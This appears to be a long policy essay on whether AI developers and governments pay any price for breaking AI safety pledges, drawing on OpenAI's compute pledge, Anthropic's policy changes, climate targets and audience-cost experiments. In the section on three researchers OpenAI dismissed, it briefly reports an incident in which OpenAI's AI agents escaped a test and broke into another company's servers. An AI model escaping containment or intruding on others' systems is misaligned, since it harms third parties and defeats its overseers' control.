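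Six people familiar with the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team told Kahn that it had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had pledged, and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. Kahn published their accounts in May 2024, days after the team's two leaders announced that they were leaving and OpenAI disbanded it. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions.

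In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation put the team's share of computing power at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. That could have fit the slowest of the three schedules if the team had lasted into its fourth year. OpenAI could have used this defence for three years, and outsiders would have had no figures to challenge it with.

The public found out about the broken pledge because insiders spoke anonymously to a reporter. Some of them feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Without them, outsiders would have seen an ambitious announcement followed, that December, by a research paper from the team, and the company would have appeared to be keeping its word.

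The White House study shows how easily such a failure can escape notice. OpenAI received the point for advancing AI safety research despite reports that it had denied its best-known safety team the promised resources. Wang and colleagues did not use journalism as evidence, so those reports could not affect the score.

### Which broken promises are easiest to see

These cases suggest a rough ranking of pledges, from the easiest to check to the hardest:

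| Pledge | What outsiders can see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a document by a set date | Whether it exists the next morning | Whether staff follow it |
| Test a model before release | The release date and any published report | When the tests took place and how thorough they were |
| Spend a stated amount on safety | Announcements, job advertisements and research papers | The amount, and what the company counts towards it |
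| Keep model weights secure | Published policies, and thefts that become public | Weak defences, and thefts that nobody noticed |
| Pause if a model becomes too dangerous | A delayed release or a rewritten policy | Whether the trigger has arrived, and whether training has continued |

Broken spending pledges are easier to detect than broken security pledges because a company has records that could show whether it spent what it promised, but it may not know that a sufficiently skilled intruder has breached its security.

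A promise to pause is hardest to check because outsiders would have to establish both that a model had become dangerous and that the company had carried on regardless. The company usually runs the tests for danger itself, and its own staff may disagree about the results, as Karnofsky's account of Anthropic suggests. A promise not to release a dangerous model is easier to check than a promise not to train one, since everyone can see a release. It would also be reasonable to rank security promises, rather than promises to pause, as the hardest to check.

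The promises that are easiest to check tend to restrain a company least. A small team can publish a safety framework in a few months, while a company that pauses development could lose its position in the market. A company that worries only about public embarrassment will concentrate on publishing documents.

In the worked example, outsiders' chance of detecting a broken pledge must exceed 15% for the careful firm to keep its pledge and 25% for the careless firm not to make one. Their chance of noticing a missed publication date is well above both thresholds, but they might have less than a 15% chance of finding a hidden security weakness.

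### What an outside audit would add

An auditor with access to a company's internal records could help most with the pledges in the middle of the ranking. The auditor could check dated test logs to see whether staff tested a model before its release, and usage records to see how much computing power a safety team received. For security, the auditor could try to steal the model's weights and tell the public only whether the attempt succeeded. This would give outsiders some evidence about the company's defences without revealing how to get past them.

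Audits would help less with a promise to pause. An auditor could confirm that the company had run the right tests and had not concealed the results. If the results were ambiguous, the auditor would face the same difficult judgement as the company's staff, but would not have a product launch depending on the answer.

An auditor can deter some cheating by inspecting only a sample of releases. If an auditor examines a randomly chosen quarter of a company's releases, finds 90% of the breaches among them and publishes the results, the chance of detection is 22.5%. In the worked example, that is enough to make the careful firm keep its pledge, but the careless firm still pledges and cheats. If the auditor examines half of the releases, the chance rises to 45% and the careless firm no longer pledges. Outsiders learn nothing if the findings stay private, which is a serious weakness in the White House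 accord's arrangements for auditors.

Companies already use some outside testers, but few come close to being auditors. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that almost no company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay some of their testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish their findings. OpenAI also indicated that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. An audit of what happens before a public release would miss any harm done during that period.

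An auditor also needs a promise specific enough to check. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state its goal and what evidence would show that the company had met it. They suggest that companies then report their progress, for instance after six months. OpenAI could have done this in 2023 by publishing a yearly schedule for its 20% compute pledge and letting an outsider confirm each year's figure.

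## Whether customers, investors and employees punish broken pledges

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had not given its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. OpenAI kept growing, and by the end of February 2026 it had 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store* (2026). Some people may have minded the broken promise, but any loss to OpenAI was too small to show in those figures.

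An AI company depends on its customers, investors and employees, but these groups differ in how much of its conduct they can see and in whether a broken safety pledge hurts them.

### Customers and the Pentagon contract

Customers can judge a chatbot by using it, but most hear about its developer's safety practices only through the news. They can switch to a competitor, and individuals can do so easily. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 people who use AI assistants, found that they routinely use two or three. Individuals may also bring in more revenue than their own subscriptions. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), Anthropic told prospective investors that people who use Claude on their own later push for it at work.

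Many people switched away from ChatGPT at the end of February 2026, just after Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract for refusing to loosen its limits on military use of Claude and OpenAI signed a contract of its own. Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before, according to Lee's (2026) analysis for the market research firm Sensor Tower, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. From then until 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged about three times their level over the previous 30 days. One-star reviews of the app in Apple's App Store rose by 775% on the Saturday and doubled again on the Sunday.

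Sensor Tower estimated these changes from one day to the next:

| Measure | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| US downloads, Friday 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| US downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| US daily users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| US daily users, Sunday 1 March | −5% | +8% |
| Daily users worldwide, Monday 2 March | +3% | +10% |

Claude reached first place in the US App Store that Saturday, up from 124th a month earlier.

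The effect on OpenAI's business was smaller than these percentages suggest. Lee does not say how many people removed the app. Lee puts Saturday's daily users only 2% below the previous week's number, so part of that day's fall may have been the usual weekend dip in an app people use for work and study. ChatGPT also had 60 times Claude's mobile audience, so a 10% rise for Claude equalled about 0.17% of ChatGPT's users.

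Claude was already climbing the App Store rankings before the dispute, entering the top ten on 13 February after Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that played on OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Anthropic had also recently made it easier for people to transfer another chatbot's memory of them to Claude.

By mid-March ChatGPT was back in first place, and 9to5Mac called the backlash "short-lived". Uninstalls stayed high for longer. According to later Sensor Tower data reported by Futurism, they were 413% higher than a year earlier in March and 132% higher in April. But ChatGPT also had more users by then. The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* puts growth in its monthly users at 78% in April. If that figure is also year over year, uninstalls per user had risen by about 30%.

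ChatGPT's growth slowed that spring, but its lead had already been shrinking. The research firm Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT's share of daily US chatbot users fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year before the dispute, while Google's Gemini gained.

Altman responded to the criticism by writing that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and promising to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. Customers were not the only people complaining, so their pressure may not fully explain the response.

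### A disliked deal or a broken promise

These users were probably not punishing a broken pledge. OpenAI said that its contract contained the safeguards Anthropic had wanted. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), people who called on social media for others to drop ChatGPT were objecting to the Pentagon deal itself. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats the surge as evidence that Anthropic's mission may be good for its business. On that reading, customers were rewarding Anthropic for holding to its position.

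Anthropic's record that week also counts against the idea that customers were enforcing safety pledges. Its new Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the general promise to pause, took effect on 24 February. Four days later, Claude was the most popular app in the US App Store. People choosing a chatbot on ethical grounds that weekend moved towards a company that had just withdrawn one of the industry's most prominent safety pledges. Many of them had probably not heard about the change, and others may have known but cared more about surveillance and weapons. A journalist could explain in a headline that Anthropic had refused the Pentagon, but few people outside the field could have said what the old policy required.

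App data can't show why users switch. A survey experiment could get closer by telling one group that a company had signed an unpopular contract, telling another that the same contract also broke a published promise, and asking both whether they would switch. The difference between their answers would measure how much the broken promise itself mattered.

Customers have also made OpenAI reverse a product decision. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after users protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) finds that some protesters had built their work around the model and others had become emotionally attached to it. They objected strongly to having no choice. These users knew immediately what they had lost, but users rarely know when a chatbot has had two weeks of safety tests instead of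 six. The reversal lasted only about six months, until OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, as *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts.

Large business customers have more power. Two of them account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and many people believe they are SpaceX and Microsoft. A customer of that size could ask for evidence about safety tests before signing a contract. But it is buying access to capable models, and a developer that keeps a promise to pause will deliver its next model late. In the clearest case of a large customer punishing an AI company over its safeguards, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping them.

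### Investors and missed climate targets

Companies have to tell prospective investors what could go wrong. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its stock-market filing to risks, including "existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors can sell a company's shares or refuse to buy them. In many companies they can also outvote management, but Anthropic's founders collectively control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, as Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

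Corporate climate targets are a useful comparison because thousands of companies have set them voluntarily and some of the targets have expired. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, studied 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They used the companies' reports to CDP, which collects climate data, and included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of the relevant emissions. They counted a target as "disappeared" if the company kept reporting to CDP but stopped mentioning the unmet target before its final result was due.

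| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release about it | Received media coverage of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 (61%) | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 (8%) | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (31%) | 0 | 0 |

Some companies may have dropped a target because they had replaced it with a more ambitious one. But 63% of the companies whose results the researchers could calculate would have missed the target they dropped. If the same share applies to all 320 companies that dropped targets, more than a quarter of the companies in the full sample missed their targets, about three times the number that reported failing. The pandemic explains little of this, since only 15% of the 320 dropped their targets in 2020.

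The researchers then looked for penalties. They compared each company's share price over the three days around the release of the results with what they would have expected from the wider market, and found no significant reaction when a company failed. They also found no significant rise in shareholder proposals about the environment, fall in the company's environmental ratings or change in the tone of its press coverage.

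Announcing a target brought companies better press and better environmental ratings, but no significant rise in their share price. Jiang and colleagues call this an opportunity for a "free lunch". They also found, as sceptics of AI pledges would expect, that companies setting targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, perhaps because they had noticed that nobody punished failure.

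Only FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear received media coverage for missing their targets. The headlines about FedEx and Kraft Heinz mentioned the failure. From the day before the article to ten days after, FedEx's shares did 4.2% worse than expected and Kraft Heinz's did 5.8% worse. Shareholders at both companies submitted environmental proposals the next year. Share prices can fall for many reasons, so these two cases are only weak evidence that publicity matters.

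All three companies had admitted in their own sustainability reports that they missed their targets, which is apparently how journalists found out. Of the companies that missed their targets and whose reports the researchers could find, two-thirds had admitted nothing, and they escaped attention. An AI company that announces it is weakening a safety policy takes the same risk FedEx did. Mistral, which never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, is more like the companies whose targets disappeared.

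Reporters covered 3 of the 88 failures (3.4%). If the chance of detection in the worked example were that low, the expected loss from a penalty of 40 would be about 1.4, so both the careful and the careless firm would break their pledges.

A broken AI safety pledge is more likely to make the news than a missed emissions target, because reporters follow the leading AI developers much more closely than they follow a clothing maker. But an emissions target has a number and a final year, which most AI safety pledges lack. Investors do punish companies that miss their profit forecasts, where auditors check the figures and everyone knows when they will come out.

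### Anthropic's fundraising after it dropped the pause pledge

Anthropic had no trouble raising money after it withdrew its promise to pause. On 28 May 2026, three months after the change, it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Its previous round, which closed in February shortly before the new policy took effect, had valued it at $380 billion (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding*, 2026).

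Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* presents the withdrawn pledge and the later fundraising as a damning sequence, but their order doesn't prove that one led to the other. Anthropic (2026) said in its May announcement that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, which would explain much of investors' enthusiasm whatever its safety policy was. OpenAI had raised money at a valuation of $852 billion that March, so investors were eager to put money into AI generally. They might have paid more or less for Anthropic if it had kept the pledge, and we know only that withdrawing it did not stop them from investing.

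The stock-market listing in November is slightly more informative, because buyers had a long document to read first. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic will welcome outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Investors who knew this still placed orders worth more than $500 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. That was more than five times what the company raised.

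On 24 November Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price of $83. Axios published its report about frightened staff at Anthropic and OpenAI the same day, but the report probably had little to do with the fall. The shares had been falling since their first day of trading, during a wider fall in technology stocks. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* thought the offer had been overpriced and worried about a slowdown in building data centres.

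Investors may prefer that a company break some of its pledges. Anthropic told them that new models drive its revenue and that remaining at the frontier inherently involves a continuous series of releases, which a pause would interrupt. It also wrote that it believed the market would reward reliable and trustworthy AI, but it called the returns on its safety spending unclear and did not disclose the amount, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

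Shareholders have more reason to fear an accident than a broken promise. A filing for Anthropic investors warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and new regulation for all of them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives shareholders a reason to want developers to be careful. But a company that keeps its pledges may still lose money because a rival broke its own, and the rival bears only part of the loss.

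### Why employees have leverage, and what weakens it

Employees know far more about what happens inside an AI company than anyone else who might punish it. A safety researcher may know whether a test took place before a release, or how many chips a team received. Employees can object internally, tell outsiders or leave.

AI researchers are scarce, and rivals are eager to hire them. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and had earned $35 billion over the previous twelve months, or $6.6 million per employee. The company would lose less than that if one person resigned, but much more if a group with rare skills left together. A threat by OpenAI's staff to leave brought Altman back in November 2023, though they weren't enforcing a safety pledge.

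A researcher acting alone is in a weaker position. Much of their pay is in shares that they receive over several years, so they may lose a lot of money by resigning early. If they stay and speak out, they risk lowering the value of their shares.

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Within a week, the company told former employees that it would not enforce the terms. People who had already signed may have kept quiet about a broken pledge for years, and outsiders would have had no way to know.

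Employees who have sold shares can better afford to resign or object. Anthropic's listing allowed some employees to sell part of their holdings from the first day of trading. Its employees can also vote on certain special matters through a separate class of shares. According to Mowshowitz, they and the founders can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But employees cannot use this arrangement to overrule the founders, so it gives them little power over a pledge the founders want to drop.

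Confidentiality is a further obstacle, because anyone who publicly accuses a company of breaking a promise usually needs the company's own documents to prove it.

### Resignations

OpenAI lost much of its senior safety staff in 2024. John Schulman, a co-founder who led its alignment work, went to Anthropic that August, and Lilian Weng, who led its safety work, left in November. In July 2024, OpenAI replaced its head of preparedness, who is responsible for catastrophic risks, without a public announcement. The next holder, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role by April 2025 and disclosed this on LinkedIn afterward. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes these changes. Some of these people may simply have wanted a different job. Candela said he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team.

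David Robinson gave clearer reasons for leaving OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". He blamed OpenAI's culture because he thought the company was too confident that it could solve problems as they arose, and he recommended learning from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation.

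Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) reports that Robinson thought he ought to have stayed and fought for a different approach, but found that next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. When the most worried employees resign, the remaining staff are less likely to object the next time.

His essay warned the public about OpenAI but didn't identify a specific broken promise that anyone could act on. OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and that it paused training or held back models when necessary.

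In the week Robinson's resignation became public, OpenAI cancelled the release of a next-generation model after its researchers found safety problems in internal tests, and suspended training of its most advanced models, according to Mediafax's *Un responsabil cu siguranța de la OpenAI a demisionat*. Unlike employees who resign, those who stay can sometimes stop a release before the company breaks a pledge.

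### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring.

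Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings about the loss of monitoring. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces these statements.

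OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described. In the statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It did not say what the researchers had shared or with whom, and said it generally keeps such matters private.

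Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because a company that wanted to silence a critic could issue the same statement as one that had dismissed someone for mishandling secrets. A company must be able to dismiss people for that, and it may be unable to explain the case without revealing the secrets.

OpenAI's remaining employees face the same uncertainty about what the three fired researchers did, so they can't be sure which conversations with an outside evaluator are safe. The cautious choice is to have fewer such conversations. The dismissals could therefore discourage disclosure even if they were fully justified. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the three feared this had already happened.

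In September OpenAI had publicly pledged to let outside safety auditors work inside the company. In their parting letter, the researchers urged it not to use their dismissal as a pretext for backing out. They also asked it to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations and was finalising contracts with the assessors.

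Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that OpenAI would have expressed support for the recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them. He wanted a costly signal, meaning evidence that staff could work with outsiders and criticise the company without damaging their careers. Publishing clear written rules would be a start, because OpenAI would give up some of its freedom to dismiss people for contacts the rules allowed.

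Before the dismissals, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI's tolerance of such remarks had been decent evidence of its openness, but the dismissals made that evidence much weaker.

### The warnings of November 2026

Employees run less risk when they act together or anonymously. Jasmine Wang was one of 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and she guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading developers. They asked for a rule that would bind every company, so no signatory had to accuse an employer of breaking its word.

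On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the companies could safely release their most powerful models, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Some thought the problems were fixable and others wanted training to stop, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. That fear was about future conduct, and the reports of the story mention no particular pledge that either company had broken.

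Politicians reacted quickly to the article. According to International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the next year.

OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and it had delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. By the end of the month, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Its employees' worries may have contributed to that decision, but the company had its own reasons to worry about those models.

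### Who has made companies pay

Customers are the only one of these groups whose punishment of an AI company is clear in the data. For a few days, they left ChatGPT at several times the usual rate over a military contract that was easy to understand and that many of them disliked, and OpenAI promised to change it. They did not react measurably when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause or when OpenAI withheld computing power from its safety team.

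Investors have not visibly punished any AI developer for breaking or withdrawing a safety pledge, and the climate study suggests that they rarely do so in other industries. Employees have certainly hurt their companies by leaving, though nobody has measured how much, and most of those who gave reasons complained about carelessness in general.

In the worked example, a company caught breaking its pledge loses 40. If the real penalty were below 6, even the careful firm would do better to break its pledge, even if it were certain to be caught. With a penalty between 6 and 10, the careful firm would keep its pledge, but the careless firm would still make the pledge and break it.

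Employees may do more to expose broken pledges than to punish them. Anonymous staff revealed what had happened to the 20% compute pledge, and an investigator like METR depends on people who are willing to explain what they saw. Someone else usually has to act on what employees disclose. Customers are most likely to act when they would have objected to the conduct even without a pledge.

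## Whether political leaders pay for breaking AI pledges

Presidents and prime ministers also make AI pledges, and political scientists developed the idea of audience costs with such leaders in mind. Four groups can punish a leader who breaks a pledge. Voters can remove the leader, but only at an election, when they are also weighing other issues. Legislators can act sooner by holding hearings, refusing funding or passing a law that takes the decision away from the leader. Allies can cooperate less or buy their technology elsewhere. A rival state can stop keeping its side of a bargain.

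Most of the experimental evidence concerns voters, and the crises in it are about war.

### Experiments on leaders who back down

History is a poor guide to the size of audience costs because leaders who expect heavy penalties for bluffing avoid it, so the heaviest penalties rarely occur. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by putting experiments in opinion surveys. People read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the US president had said America would stay out, and it then stayed out. Others read that the president had threatened to intervene and then did nothing.

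American troops stayed home in both versions, but the president's public rating was 16 percentage points worse after an empty threat. Tomz found a penalty in a wide range of circumstances, and it was larger when the president escalated further before backing down. When asked why they disapproved, 72% of people objected that the president had said one thing and done another.

A president can also break a promise to keep out of a war, as Abraham Lincoln did when he sent troops into Virginia in 1861. Levy, McKoy and colleagues added this case to Tomz's design in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015) and ran the experiment online with 2,226 Americans. Some of those who read about a change of course also read that the president had cited new information suggesting the change was in America's interests, and that military experts agreed.

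| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval with new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will stay out" | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| "We will send troops" | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| "We will send troops" | Sent troops | 53% | Not tested |
| "We will stay out" | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

Among presidents who ended up doing the same thing, breaking a threat lowered popularity by 22 points and breaking a promise lowered it by 12. Both penalties disappeared when the president changed course because of new information. A president who dropped a threat for that reason was more popular than one who had never made a threat, and a president who broke a promise for that reason was about as popular as one who had threatened war and gone to war.

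Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz introduced the new-information test in 2012. In their experiment, 33% approved of a president who never got involved and 39% approved of one who made a threat and then withdrew it in response to new information, though the difference could have been due to chance. Partisanship doesn't seem to change the pattern much. In *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers and colleagues, 2019), voters of both parties punished Donald Trump about equally for backing down, and a justification reduced the penalty.

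### What voters may really be punishing

Unlike the president who stays out, the president who backs down in these experiments has both threatened war and been inconsistent. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that people punish both, and they call the penalty for the threat a belligerence cost. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) also questions whether the standard survey stories isolate the penalty that the theory describes.

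The figures from Levy and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the two parts. Suppose a president loses *b* points for making a threat, whatever happens next, and *c* points for inconsistency in either direction. A president who backs out of a threat loses both, so *b* + *c* = 22. A president who breaks a promise to stay out loses only *c*, but is compared with a president who lost *b* for making a threat, so *c* − *b* = 12. That makes *c* 17 and *b* 5. On these assumptions, a leader loses as much support for breaking a promise as for breaking a threat, and the apparent gap arises because some people dislike threats.

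Historical evidence supports the theory much less. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders avoided clear commitments. They warned of "grave consequences" without saying what would trigger them or when, so the public had no firm statement to hold them to. When a leader did back down, people cared more about whether the policy was sensible than whether it matched an earlier speech. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that wanted peace punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

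A defender of audience cost theory can reply that leaders speak vaguely because they fear the penalty. But Snyder and Borghard think leaders avoid reckless bluffs mainly because bluffing is bad policy. They found audience costs in only a few cases, as a secondary influence, and in those cases the public had wanted a hard line before the leader said anything.

That fits what happened when customers left ChatGPT over a military contract they disliked, and it suggests when a leader might suffer for abandoning an AI pledge. In October 2026, the polling partnership AP-NORC published a survey titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Americans who hold that view would probably object if a president abandoned a promise to be careful with AI, but many of them would object to the carelessness even if the president had never made a promise.

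### Threats and reassurances

A government that promises to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons is reassuring others, not threatening them. The closest equivalent in the experiments is the promise to stay out.

The penalty for breaking that promise is the less certain of the two. Takei and Paolino repeated the test in 2023 and did not find it, but Takei concluded from a 2025 survey experiment, which Patell and Guest cite, that audience costs can make assurances credible. Given both results, it would be reasonable to expect some penalty but unwise to rely on it.

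New information probably also reduces the political penalty for breaking AI pledges, which makes the pledges weaker. A leader who wants to drop an AI safety promise will nearly always have intelligence that a rival is pulling ahead and experts who say the country must respond. This kind of excuse worked in the experiment by Levy and colleagues, and the public usually can't see the intelligence. If voters accepted the excuse half the time, the average loss in that experiment would fall from 12 points to about 7.

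Clearer wording might make people more likely to punish a leader for breaking a pledge. Levy and colleagues suggest that people punish broken threats more than broken promises to stay out of a conflict because a threat names the event that triggers it, while listeners may hear "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now". They did not test this explanation. If it is right, a leader who broke a promise never to let software launch a nuclear weapon, whatever a rival did, would risk more punishment than one who broke a promise of "responsible" use.

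Some AI pledges are closer to threats, such as a government's pledge to block any model that fails a safety test. Voters who support the policy might punish the government for backing down. Citing new information would be an even more effective excuse here, since approval across the six groups was highest for the president who withdrew a threat for that reason.

Reassuring a rival is harder still, because the rival has to infer from a gesture on one issue what the state intends on others. Yoder argues that a state with hostile aims will make concessions on matters its rival cares little about and hope that the rival generalises from them. In bargaining, by contrast, a state gets more of what it wants by being honest about which issues it cares about.

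A rival also has to believe that the leader would suffer politically at home for breaking a pledge. Snyder and Borghard doubt that authoritarian governments see democratic politics this way. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary*, a survey experiment with 1,404 people in the United States, is more encouraging. It found that people on the receiving end of a threat correctly perceived that the other country's leader would suffer politically for backing down. But the participants were ordinary Americans, not the officials in Beijing and Moscow who would have to interpret an American pledge correctly.

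### Military AI and "democratic AI"

The first of the two government case studies in "Decoding Intentions" is about how the major powers signal their intentions on military AI and autonomous weapons. In the brief's scheme, a government ties its hands when it issues a policy statement or votes in an international body.

The United States had made such a statement in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. According to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, the US updated it that November and added signatories including Britain, Japan and Libya. The declaration is not a treaty and does not bind anyone.

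American policy has since moved away from joint statements. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the United States, China, Russia and Israel all refused to sign a declaration at the third international summit on responsible military AI, in Spain. It quotes Horowitz, who also studied presidents' excuses, warning that talks on binding rules may lose touch with what armies are doing. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American advocacy group, notes that the Secretary of War wants the military to adopt AI at "wartime speed", and asks Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in the use of lethal force. In November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, but The Science Diplomat reported that the US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

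No audience has visibly punished Washington for refusing to sign a new declaration. The refusal broke no promise, and the 2023 declaration is loose enough for the Pentagon to move quickly without contradicting it. The refusal is still informative, because a government that thought such declarations were worthless would have had little reason to turn one down. Washington may have expected a signature to be awkward later.

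The second case was American promotion of "democratic AI", by which CSET means building protections for human rights, civil liberties, data and privacy into the design and use of AI. President Biden issued his executive order on AI in the same month that the brief came out. Owen Daniels discussed the order in an op-ed that December and stressed that governments need to signal clearly, according to CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023). The order called for a memorandum on AI and national security, which Biden issued a year later. Researchers who annotated the memorandum for CNAS (2024) highlighted the statements in which the administration tried to balance advanced AI with national security and human rights.

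Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, as he had campaigned on doing, so he was not breaking his own word. National pledges have a serious weakness in that a successor can drop them this way. The experiments do not test for it, because in every one the same president makes and breaks the promise. Voters have no reason to punish a new leader for dropping a predecessor's promise, and may have elected the new leader to do it. From the day of the election, allies and rivals that had relied on the promise were dealing with an incoming president who would face almost no political penalty for abandoning it.

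The charge of hypocrisy that the brief had warned about became easier to make in 2026, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. CSET had observed that signals can be powerful when a government and its companies convey the same message, but in this dispute foreign governments heard different messages from the Pentagon and Anthropic.

### Three recent pledges

National pledges made since the brief differ greatly in how easily anyone could catch a breach and in who would mind.

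| Pledge | Main audience | Observable breach | Likely penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China, 2024: humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each other's governments | A public change of doctrine, or a leak | The other side abandons its own restraint |
| US, 2025: supply American AI to partner countries | Foreign governments and customers | Access stops | Partners pay for alternatives |
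| UK, 2026: seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI | Parliament and other G20 members | No proposal during Britain's 2027 presidency | Criticism in Parliament and the press |

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the nuclear statement when they met in Peru in November 2024. American policy goes somewhat further. According to *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), it forbids government agencies to use AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

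DiNapoli notes that the phrase "in the loop" simplifies people's part in automated processes. On one reading, an officer who has thirty seconds to approve a computer's assessment of an attack is still in the loop. Neither government can inspect the other's command system to find out how much the officer really decides, so each is very unlikely to detect a breach until a crisis, and by then a penalty would come too late to help.

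The pledge is still fairly believable, mainly because no leader wants software to start a nuclear war, rather than because audiences would punish a leader for breaking it. Both leaders would probably have acted the same way without the pledge. By Yoder's reasoning, China therefore learns very little from it about how the United States would use AI in cyberattacks or drones, which may worry China more.

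The American government's handling of access to advanced models is almost the reverse. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government said it would export American AI, including models, to every country willing to join an American alliance. In 2026 it blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model. Customers notice at once when a model stops working, and a government that has built services on it has a lot to lose.

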